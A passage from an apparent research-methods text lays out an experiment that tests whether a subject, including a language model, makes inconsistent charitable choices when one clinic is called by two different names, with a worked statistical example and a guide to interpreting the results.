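3. The subject makes the choice many times under each name. The tester varies the order of the options and whether "yes" means giving to the clinic or to the library, and repeats some questions word for word.
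4. The tester offers to record a gift to the clinic under the other name for one coin, which comes out of the gift.
5. The tester shows the subject its answers under both names, repeats that there is only one clinic, and asks for both choices again.

For a language model, the last step has to take place within one conversation. The tester should also invite the subject to reconsider different answers about two clinics that really are different. If the subject makes those answers match as often as it does for two descriptions of one clinic, the changes may only reflect a tendency to please the tester.

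Suppose a model gives to the clinic in 80 per cent of 200 runs under the first name and 50 per cent of 200 runs under the second. If the name made no difference, chance would produce a gap of more than about 9 points only one time in twenty, so the 30-point gap is unlikely to be noise. To measure the effect of ignorance, a second group of subjects can make the same choices before and after learning that the clinic has two names.

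If the gap closes as soon as the second group learns that the two names refer to the same thing, ignorance explains the gap. If a subject passes the check in the first step but closes the gap only after seeing its answers together, it knew the names referred to the same thing but failed to apply that knowledge. If a subject keeps the gap and gives up a coin to change the name, it has a preference about the name itself. If it keeps the gap but won't give up a coin, it may have no settled preference between the clinic and the library, and choose based on the name.
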